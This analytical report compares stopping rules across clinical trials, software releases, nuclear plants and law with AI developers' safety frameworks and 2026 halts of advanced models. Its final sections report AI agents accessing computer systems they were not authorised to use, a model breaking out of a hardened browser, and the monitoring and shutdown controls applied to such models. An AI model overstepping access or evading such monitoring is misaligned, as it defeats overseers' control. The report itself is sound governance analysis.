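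The 2002 crossing also depended on a technical choice made years earlier. The designers expected hormones to take up to ten years to have their full effect on cancer, so the planned calculation gave less weight to cancers that appeared early. Without the weights, the February figure would have been −2.05, short of the −2.32 boundary, and the figure for blood clots in the lungs would have been −3.23, just short of its own boundary of −3.25. Under a strict rule, the designers' choice of statistic would have determined whether the trial stopped.

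#### The 2004 halt

The trial of oestrogen alone did not cross any boundary. By August 2003, 144 women taking oestrogen had suffered a stroke, compared with 106 taking the placebo. The 41 per cent increase in risk was the same as in the other trial. But the oestrogen group had fewer hip fractures and, unexpectedly, fewer breast cancers. The number of women who had suffered at least one event in the global index was also the same in both groups, at 623.

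*Important Notice About Your Study Pills* (2004), the letter that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) eventually sent to participants, explains that the board could not agree. Some members wanted to stop the pills, and others preferred to send participants a very clear letter about the risks and benefits. The funding institute set up a separate committee to review the results, and in February 2004 the NIH stopped the pills. It considered a higher risk of stroke unacceptable in healthy volunteers when the pills did not prevent heart disease, and it thought another year of treatment was unlikely to change the findings.

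The index counted a stroke and a hip fracture equally, so it could not reflect the extra weight that the NIH in effect gave strokes once it saw the results. Anderson and colleagues report that the designers had considered weighting diseases by severity but struggled to settle on the weights.

Later evidence on the decision is mixed. *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer* reports that three follow-ups, the longest averaging 11.8 years, all found fewer invasive breast cancers among women who had taken oestrogen alone. The benefit was therefore probably real, but so was the risk of stroke, and the early stop shortened treatment by only about a year.

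A funder can close a trial against the advice of its data monitoring committee, as happened in Britain in 2002. After the American results that year, the British investigators argued for continuing their trial, and their steering and data monitoring committees supported them. The Medical Research Council, which funded the trial, closed it that October. According to *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)*, key staff left before they could code and analyse the data, which delayed the main findings for a long time.

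### Graded software releases

Software companies often try a new version, called a canary, on a small share of live traffic before releasing it to everyone. A program compares the canary with a baseline, which is a copy of the current version started at the same time.

Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* presents a tool that Google and Netflix built to make this comparison. It runs statistical tests on measures that the company chooses, such as error rates and response times, and combines the results into a score. The release software Spinnaker uses Kayenta, and its guide *How canary judgment works* explains that the score is the percentage of measures that pass, so nine out of ten gives a score of 90 per cent.

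The company sets two thresholds. A score above the upper one lets the release continue, and a score below the lower one triggers a rollback. A score between them goes to a person for approval, as *Google Taps Netflix for Open Source Canary Analysis* describes.

Suppose a canary has ten measures, and the company sets its thresholds at 70 and 90. Each measure has a 5 per cent chance of failing by accident if the new version is sound, and a 40 per cent chance of failing if it is faulty. The table gives the chance of each outcome in a single run.

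| Score | What happens | Sound version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or 100 | The release continues | 91.4% | 4.6% |
| 70 or 80 | An engineer decides | 8.5% | 33.6% |
| Below 70 | The program rolls the version back | 0.1% | 61.8% |

If the engineer gets four out of five marginal cases right, the company will block 1.8 per cent of sound versions and release about 11 per cent of faulty ones. If the engineer does no better than chance, those figures rise to 4.4 and 21 per cent. A single cut-off at 80, with no engineer, would block 1.2 per cent of sound versions and release 17 per cent of faulty ones, so an engineer who guessed would make both errors more often. The middle band is worth having only if the engineer knows something that the score leaves out. An engineer might see that the two failed measures were payment errors, which count the same in the score as any other two failures.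 The example assumes that measures fail independently, but in practice one fault often affects several at once.

More data can also settle a marginal score. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests three one-hour runs, each with at least 50 readings per measure. A run below the lower threshold fails the canary at once, and the final run must reach the upper threshold. If the score is marginal in the first hour, the test therefore continues without anyone having to intervene.

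Companies disagree about how much to leave to people. *Canary analysis* (2018), an article in the computing magazine *acmqueue*, describes Google's internal canary service, which reports a pass or fail with no confidence score because the release tool needs an unambiguous signal. The service can also report no verdict, in which case each team decides what the tool should do. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, which draws on experience at the navigation app Waze, sets out a release process in which an operator checks every result. This catches more of the program's mistakes, but every release has to wait for a person, who may come to approve results out of habit, as doctors do with alerts.

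### Error budgets

Google uses error budgets to decide when a team must stop making changes to a service. Each service has a target, such as working 99.9 per cent of the time, and the budget is the amount of failure the target permits. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team whose service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks must halt all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems, until the service is back within its target.

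Four weeks contain 40,320 minutes, so a target of 99.9 per cent allows about 40 minutes of complete failure. Suppose ordinary errors use the equivalent of 20 minutes. A 25-minute outage then brings the total to 45 minutes, and the team must stop releasing. If ordinary errors continue at the same rate, the freeze will last 28 days, until the outage drops out of the four-week window. If the engineers halve the rate of ordinary errors, the total falls by about a third of a minute a day and they can resume after about two weeks, which gives them a reason to make the service more reliable.

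A service that resumed at exactly 40 minutes would have no budget left, and the next small error would freeze it again. Google Cloud (2018) therefore suggests waiting for a buffer of 20 per cent of the budget, which is about eight minutes here. With that buffer, even the improved service would have to wait the full 28 days. Google Cloud concedes that a month-long freeze may be unacceptable in practice, and that a team could instead slow its releases drastically. Managers who choose to slow releases are using judgement again, when the pressure to release is strongest.

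Some teams count by the calendar month instead. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes a freeze that lasts until the service is back within its budget or the month resets. An outage on the 28th might then stop a team's releases for three days, while the same outage on the 2nd could stop them for four weeks. A rolling window removes this dependence on the date.

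The decision to block releases can also depend on a finding that only people can make. In a policy that Google Cloud describes, reliability engineers receive automated alerts when a target is at risk. If the engineers conclude that they need help, they bring in the developers. The engineers block releases once the service has used up its 30-day budget and nobody has found the root cause.

An outsider can check whether a release contained a security fix, so that exemption is hard to abuse. The exemption for the highest priority is easier to abuse, because a team that wants to release something may be able to assign that label itself.

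A freeze stops changes but leaves the service running. This suits systems that usually fail because somebody has altered them, but a faulty benefits calculation would keep making wrong decisions during the freeze. An organisation could still use the same arithmetic to trigger a halt. The system described earlier makes 20,000 decisions a week, of which 5 per cent are normally wrong. With a budget of 6 per cent over four weeks, it may make 4,800 wrong decisions, and ordinary errors account for 4,000 of these. A fault that adds 600 errors a week would use up the other 800 in about nine days. The organisation would have to estimate the total from its audits, so there would still be some false stops.

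### Enforcement discretion at nuclear plants

Nuclear power plants have stopping rules with the force of law. An American plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the safety equipment that must work and how long the reactor may run without each item. Many plants, for example, have 72 hours to repair a failed emergency diesel generator. If the repair takes longer, the operator must then shut the reactor down within a set number of hours.

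Shutting down carries its own risks, because it changes the reactor's power and temperature and relies on cooling systems working. An operator that expects to finish the repair in the eightieth hour can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a notice of enforcement discretion. The operator has to explain the problem, show that continuing would not be riskier than complying, and state how much time it needs. It must also describe its precautions, such as postponing maintenance on the remaining generators. NRC staff can decide by telephone, and both sides put the case in writing within days.

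If the NRC agrees, it declines to enforce the limit for the stated period. Running past the limit still breaches the licence, and the NRC can penalise the operator for whatever caused the generator to fail. An operator that wants a lasting change must apply to amend its licence.

NASA's manager for the shuttle boosters could waive the O-ring launch constraint himself. A nuclear plant operator that wants to keep its reactor running past a shutdown deadline must first persuade an outside body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If it can't do so before the deadline, it must shut the reactor down. Any permission expires, and the NRC publishes the letter granting it.

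The regulator still depends on the operator for most of the facts and has only hours to check them. The safe record of plants that received such notices is weak evidence that the NRC was right to grant them, since serious reactor accidents are so rare that many bad decisions would do no visible harm. The NRC may learn more from the number of requests. If operators repeatedly ask for extra time on the same repair, either the limit is too short or they are maintaining the equipment badly.

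### Open legal standards

The EU AI Act leaves even more to judgement, because it requires a halt without setting a threshold. Its provisions on halting cover high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to build the system so that a human overseer can bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

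Both duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, or from August 2, 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and national governments have since backed new dates of December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

"Reason to consider" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so two deployers with the same evidence could reach different decisions. A deployer can turn it into a rule by writing down that 34 errors in a weekly audit count as such a reason. But after a week with 36 errors, the deployer would then struggle to argue that it saw no cause for concern. Some lawyers may therefore advise their clients to leave the number out, which would weaken the rule that the company most needs.

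Perez points out that no public authority can press the stop button that Article 14 requires. The authorities' powers concern a system's place on the market. If a system breaks the rules, they can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. That may be quick enough for a recruitment tool but not for an agent that is deleting files.

Perez examined 40 instruments that govern AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere. Only seven contain binding stopping requirements, and three of those provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use, for instance by letting a regulator suspend an online service. The table lists the triggers in the three laws.

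| Law | Trigger | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer has reason to consider that the system presents a risk | The deployer must suspend it |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown, unless there is good cause to refuse |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident | Developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system; government agencies can require a suspension |

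None of these triggers is a numerical threshold. Vietnam's is the easiest for outsiders to check because it applies only after an incident, but that also makes it too late to prevent the first harm. South Korea's can apply earlier, but Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no institution is dedicated to using it.

The figure of seven in 40 depends partly on what Perez counted. Thirteen of the instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international agreements, technical standards or corporate commitments. All seven binding requirements are among the remaining fifteen. He also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. One such law requires Texas to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operational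 condition. The European trading rules described earlier are not on his list either. Legal requirements on halting are more common in industries that regulators already knew to be dangerous than for AI in general.

### Design choices

These arrangements differ most in what happens when nobody reaches a decision.

| Arrangement | Outcome if nobody decides | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's highest-priority alert | Staff should pause the activity | The safety, security and research teams |
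| Trial boundary | The trial continues | The funder, usually on the board's advice |
| Marginal canary score | The new version waits | An engineer |
| Spent error budget | Releases stay frozen | The team, for the listed exceptions |
| Nuclear licence limit | The reactor must shut down | The NRC |
| Article 26 of the AI Act | The system keeps running | The deployer |

Making it easier to stop than to continue works well when a halt does little harm and can be reversed. For example, customers still have the old version while a canary release is paused. Stopping a clinical trial, however, can destroy evidence that nobody will collect again, so it makes sense to require somebody to argue for the halt. Article 26 is harder to defend, because a deployer that never examines its system closely may never find a reason to suspend it. The duty to suspend therefore needs scheduled audits to support it.

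An organisation also has to name who may override the rule and decide what happens if those people disagree. The WHI board first failed to agree on the oestrogen-alone trial in November 2003, and participants stopped taking the pills three months later, after the funder had brought in another committee. A trading firm or an AI developer could not wait that long. Under OpenAI's deadline, a disagreement between its teams leads to a pause, provided that the teams take the word "conclusively" seriously.

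A record of overrides lets the organisation improve its thresholds. *Canary threshold calibration*, a guide from the software company OpsMx, gives an example with thresholds of 40 and 70. If a canary scores 51 and people determine that it was faulty, the company can raise the lower threshold to somewhere between 40 and 51, and the program will then decide more cases by itself. One case is weak evidence for such a change, and mistaken approvals are easier to discover than mistaken stops. Customers soon find out whether a marginal version works if an engineer approves it, but if she rolls it back, nobody learns how it would have performed unless someone tests a sample of the rejected versions.

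A critical level should not be changed because of the results it is being applied to. In August 1998 a separate trial reported that the same combined pills had raised the risk of heart disease in the first year of use. WHI's planned calculation gave early events little weight, so its board asked to see the unweighted figures as well. WHI's organisers turned down other proposed changes, such as redefining the diseases to monitor, because the reasons for them came mostly from WHI's own data. Anderson and colleagues explain that changing a plan in response to emerging results can increase the chance of a wrong conclusion. A company could adopt the same test, treating an accident at another firm as a good reason to revise a critical level at once, but not a reading one error above the level. Google's *Implementing SLOs* also says that a team should have a process for refining its targets, and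 that everyone with a stake in the service should approve them.

Restart conditions get the least attention. Some are simple. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that deliberately causes faults in a customer's system to test how well it copes. The customer can choose an alarm that stops the experiment, and nobody can resume it after that. Starting again is reasonable for a test, but a hospital or welfare agency needs a way to bring the same system back into use.

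After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under new controls, others first needed further changes, and a significant number were still paused in mid-August. Case-by-case review takes longer than applying a numerical restart condition, but it suits a company that has only just discovered what was wrong with its safeguards.

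Perez found that none of the 40 instruments fully specifies when a halted system may run again. A deployer that suspends a system under Article 26 will therefore have to set its own restart condition, and it would do better to write one before the suspension starts to cost it money.

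## The thresholds AI developers have published

The EU AI Act requires deployers to suspend a risky system but doesn't set the level of risk at which they must do so. Some AI developers have published their own levels, but these mostly govern whether to develop or release a model and hardly cover when to stop one already in use. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

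### If-then commitments

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a specified capability, the company must delay development or release until specified safeguards are in place. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, surveyed such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among their shared features.

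Under the audit rule described earlier, 34 errors halt the system however well the organisation has prepared. An if-then commitment lets a developer avoid stopping if it finishes its safeguards before its model reaches the threshold, so the developer has a reason to start early. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can support the same commitment, because developers give up little if those models never arrive.

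The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet that standard, Anthropic developed software that screens users' requests and the model's answers, according to its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

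The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need. A commitment like this sets a threshold but leaves it unclear what the developer must do if a model reaches it before the safeguards are defined. OpenAI had not specified safeguards for its highest grade either, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires it to halt further development until it has.

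### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as giving a novice enough help to make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much, such as a maximum rise in the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung draw this distinction in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those to make decisions.

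Suppose a developer will accept a rise of at most 1 in 10,000 (0.01 percentage points) in the yearly chance of a biological attack. It estimates that 200 people a year seriously try to make a weapon and that each has a one in a million chance of succeeding. If a new model raised each person's chance to ten in a million, the yearly chance of an attack would rise by about 0.18 percentage points, 18 times the limit. Safeguards that kept 95 per cent of them from getting the model's help would cut the rise to 0.009 percentage points, just under the limit. Without safeguards, even an increase from 1 to 1.5 in a million would reach the limit, so the developer might set its capability threshold there.

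The weakness is that nobody knows how many people try or how often they would succeed. If 2,000 people tried, the same safeguards would leave the risk at nine times the limit. It is easier to test whether a model gives a novice correct laboratory advice, so Koessler and her co-authors prefer capability thresholds for everyday decisions.

Capability tests measure what a model could do, preferably before it has harmed anyone, whereas the error rates and trading losses described earlier measure what a running system has done. Capability tests also have no normal range from which to calculate a threshold. A model that has crossed a capability threshold normally stays above it, while an error rate may fall once staff repair a fault, so the condition for going ahead has to concern the safeguards. A low score is weak evidence of safety, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's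 abilities. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2. It keeps the main structure that version 3.0 introduced in February. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company is rewriting the framework, but OpenAI was still applying the version 2 thresholds in September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been at version 3.1 since April.

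| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities assessed | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; sabotage in high-stakes settings; automating AI research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and evading human control |
| Grades | One threshold for each danger, with separate ones for known and novel weapons | High and Critical | Tracked and critical capability levels, with an alert threshold before each critical level |
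| Lower grade | No lower grade | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development | A risk assessment and proportionate safeguards |
| Higher grade | ASL-3 protections for weapons; disclosure of abilities and monitoring for sabotage; published safety goals for AI research | Safeguards during development too; development halts until OpenAI has specified them | Stronger safeguards, and a written safety case before release |
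| Who decides | The company; its board and a separate trust must approve some decisions | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| Exceptions | Many stronger measures depend on what rivals do | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Google may accept weaker protection if similar public models have no more |

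OpenAI's two grades, High and Critical, resemble a warning level and a critical level, except that OpenAI already holds back a release at High. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. The framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

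Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are closer to true warning levels. They should go off early enough that a model does not reach a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If it finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may reset the alert threshold. Resetting it is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but also lets people who receive an inconvenient warning move the threshold that triggered it, much as NASA's reviews of the O-rings did.

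Some of the thresholds are met only after AI development has already sped up. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first critical level for AI research once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement similarly requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

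Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse before a model is released to outsiders, but not before it is developed further. Further development does require adequate security for the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy. For the most advanced level of AI research, the company recommends very strong security but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

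All three companies allow exceptions based on what their rivals do. OpenAI's has the strictest conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Even so, the least careful developer with a comparable model would set the minimum level of safeguards for every other developer that adopted the same exception.

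### Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI sets numerical levels for its automated tests in advance, but reaching one shows only that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, and sends its recommendation to the company's leaders. The published threshold is therefore partly a standard in Kaplow's sense, because people must interpret it for each new model.

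On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. A model is Critical in this area if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

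OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. The company was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. On September 1, the company designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that grade.

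One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether Astra's abilities would extend to others. It took the cautious view that they would, but a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have cited the same uncertainty as a reason for more tests.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The most burdensome consequence of the formal designation therefore no longer applied when OpenAI made it, although the company had already delayed parts of the model's development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique of version 2, objected that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI has since described that response, but it also decides whether the response is adequate.

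### Models already in use

The frameworks provide much less guidance once a model is in use. If evidence suggests that a safeguard is not working as expected, OpenAI's framework calls for the company to validate the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind's calls for monitoring after release, which may lead the company to update its safety case and send it back for review. Neither sets a threshold at which the company must withdraw the model. Binding stopping requirements are also rare in outside rules, appearing in only seven of the 40 instruments that Perez surveyed.

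OpenAI has built controls that can stop a model while it is running. Its monitoring of Astra automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through a customer's own software stops. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company also trains models without internet access and automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has gone online. Another mechanism can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These controls stop a task or a training job, but people would still have to judge when to take a whole model out of use.

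### Anthropic's implied pause

Anthropic called its early policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The text always contained an escape clause, although readers took the commitment to mean that the company would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the clause considerably. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, it promised to press the US government to regulate.

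The policy also proved hard to follow exactly in its first year. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of changes that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The company considered the risk from these lapses minimal. In the next version, it extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed tests and noted that it could not yet predict safety margins with confidence.

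Version 3.0 replaced the policy on February 24, 2026. The table draws on Williams and Freund's comparison of the two texts.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If the company cannot keep risk acceptable | It would pause, by implication | No implied pause; a Risk Report explains the risk and why the company is proceeding |
| A model that could replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | The company must explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No separate threshold |
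| A model that doubles the pace of AI progress | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 | The company pursues published safety goals and recommends that all developers make a strong argument for safety |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 protections | In force | In force, whatever rivals do |

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it does not consider binding. It has also continued to revise its thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new versions of the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

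#### Ambiguous levels

Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the test results did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large trial in a working laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

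This explains why the thresholds failed to persuade governments and other companies, but it is a weaker reason for dropping a pause. When Anthropic had earlier been unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, and OpenAI later took a similar approach to Astra. That precaution is harder to justify for a pause, because stopping development is far more disruptive than adding a filter. If nearly every new model passed the easy tests and nobody could settle the hard ones, a rule that required a pause in cases of doubt would frequently stop development when no threshold had been crossed.

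The timing gives critics a stronger argument. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0. The organisers of the Women's Health Initiative refused to change their plan when the reasons for doing so came mostly from their own emerging results. By that standard, Anthropic's change looks suspect. But some of its reasons came from outside its tests, including rivals' conduct and a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. Anthropic had also started publishing reports on the danger of sabotage by its models because it did not want to rely on such uncertain judgements.

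#### Safeguards beyond one company's reach

Higher levels might require some safeguards that no single company can provide. Anthropic cites a report in which the RAND Corporation calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and says it is likely to need help from national security agencies. A company that promises to pause until it has such security may be promising to stop indefinitely.

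Critics can answer that the promise was meant for exactly this situation, since the case for not building a dangerous model is stronger if nobody can protect it from theft. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this option because doing so would have defeated the policy's purpose. Admitting that it would not meet a demanding standard was more honest than weakening the standard and claiming to have met it, though both options leave the company equally free to proceed.

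#### Rivals who would not stop

Anthropic also argues that if it paused while others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether this justifies carrying on depends on how much Anthropic's presence restrains those companies. Suppose a careful developer's next model adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's adds 3 per cent. If the careful developer pauses alone and the rival's risk stays the same, the total falls from about 4 per cent to 3. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the rival's risk by more than one percentage point, for instance because the rival no longer has good safety research to copy.

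There is some evidence of such influence. Within months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish frameworks. However, the policy that others imitated was the one that implied a pause. Williams and Freund also observe that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. Nobody knows how much influence a company would gain or lose by pausing.

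#### The incentive not to look

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that if crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. The public may then get a misleading picture of the risk.

Suppose two developers have the same written threshold, and each would eventually lose $2 billion if it failed to declare a real crossing. Declaring the crossing would avoid this loss. The first developer would then have to spend $100 million on safeguards, so a declaration is worth making once the chance of a crossing exceeds 5 per cent. The second would have to pause at a cost of $1.5 billion, so it will wait until the chance reaches 75 per cent. The second developer therefore needs far stronger evidence before it will act.

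The same weakness affects any stopping rule whose owner controls the measurement, as with the manager who cut her weekly audit from 400 decisions to 100. One remedy is to remove the consequence; another is to let someone with no stake in the release decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, which would preserve both the pause and an honest reading. Anthropic argued in early 2026 that no well-established organisation existed to review its risk reports more broadly. Williams and Freund reply that the company could have helped to create one by promising to work with it. In October, Anthropic gave staff of the evaluator METR access much like that of its own employees, which weakens the claim that outsiders could not do the job. METR's staff do not, however, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

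#### Whether it was ever a commitment

Some critics conclude that a policy was never a commitment if its author can rewrite it. Elster's definition of binding oneself supports them, because Anthropic had set up nothing in the outside world that could hold it to its policy. Karnofsky largely concedes the point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company could always revise the policy but that readers could easily get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

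The policy still had some effect. Breaking it openly would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and the company credits it with prompting staff to build the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic kept the commitment while the safeguards came at what it calls a reasonable cost, but revised it before the most demanding parts applied.

The escape clause is a weaker answer to the complaint that people had relied on the promise. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund find that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pause and failed to correct it. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on the policy, and some may now use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change and explained its reasons before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. People who had depended on the old policy could at least adjust, which they could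 not have done if the company had quietly invoked the clause.

#### GovAI's verdict and later changes

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models the company uses only internally.

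They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, but fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but then it would have been tempted to understate the risk that its model added. They prefer the third option, which is to drop the promise openly and add new measures. They don't consider a fourth option, keeping the pause and having an outside body decide whether the escape clause applied. They do suggest smaller binding steps, such as requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also warn that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

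Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed one of its published goals almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, and tested it against the combined findings of outsiders it had paid to do the same. A published goal can evidently lead to work without being binding. But Anthropic had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and it assessed the result itself.

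In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, whereas the old policy had implied a duty to pause. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers needed to slow down. He outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself, which partly answers Williams and Freund's criticism that a company that blames collective action problems should push harder for regulation. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models the same month, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

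Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Such a halt would be discretionary, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. An outsider who shares that doubt cannot check the promise against any published threshold.

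## Whether thresholds or judgement decided the halts of AI models

Between June and November 2026, the US government and two AI developers caused five known halts of advanced models or their training. Three of the five followed incidents in which AI agents accessed computer systems they were not supposed to. The table shows whether anyone had published a threshold before each halt, whether the model had reached it, who decided, and what ended the halt. OpenAI's August 18 announcement covered two overlapping decisions, which are in separate rows.

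| What stopped | Published level | Reached? | Who decided | What ended the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to July 1 | None | – | The US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the halt to all users | A new filter against the known way round the safeguards |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models, two weeks from July | None for such incidents | – | OpenAI | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
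| Parts of the development of OpenAI's Astra, from August 7 | Critical cybersecurity capability | Possibly on August 7; confirmed on September 1 | OpenAI | New security requirements; the largest training run restarted on August 28 |
| Anthropic's training of unreleased models, several weeks, disclosed around September 1 | None that required a pause | – | Anthropic | No condition reported |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models, from late September | None for such incidents | – | OpenAI | To resume once OpenAI was "confident" of additional safeguards |
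| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model, November to January | An unpublished "higher standard" | Anthropic judged that it fell short | Anthropic | To start in January if Anthropic is satisfied |

Only Astra's row contains a published level. People made the other decisions without one, although some of them may have had private criteria.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

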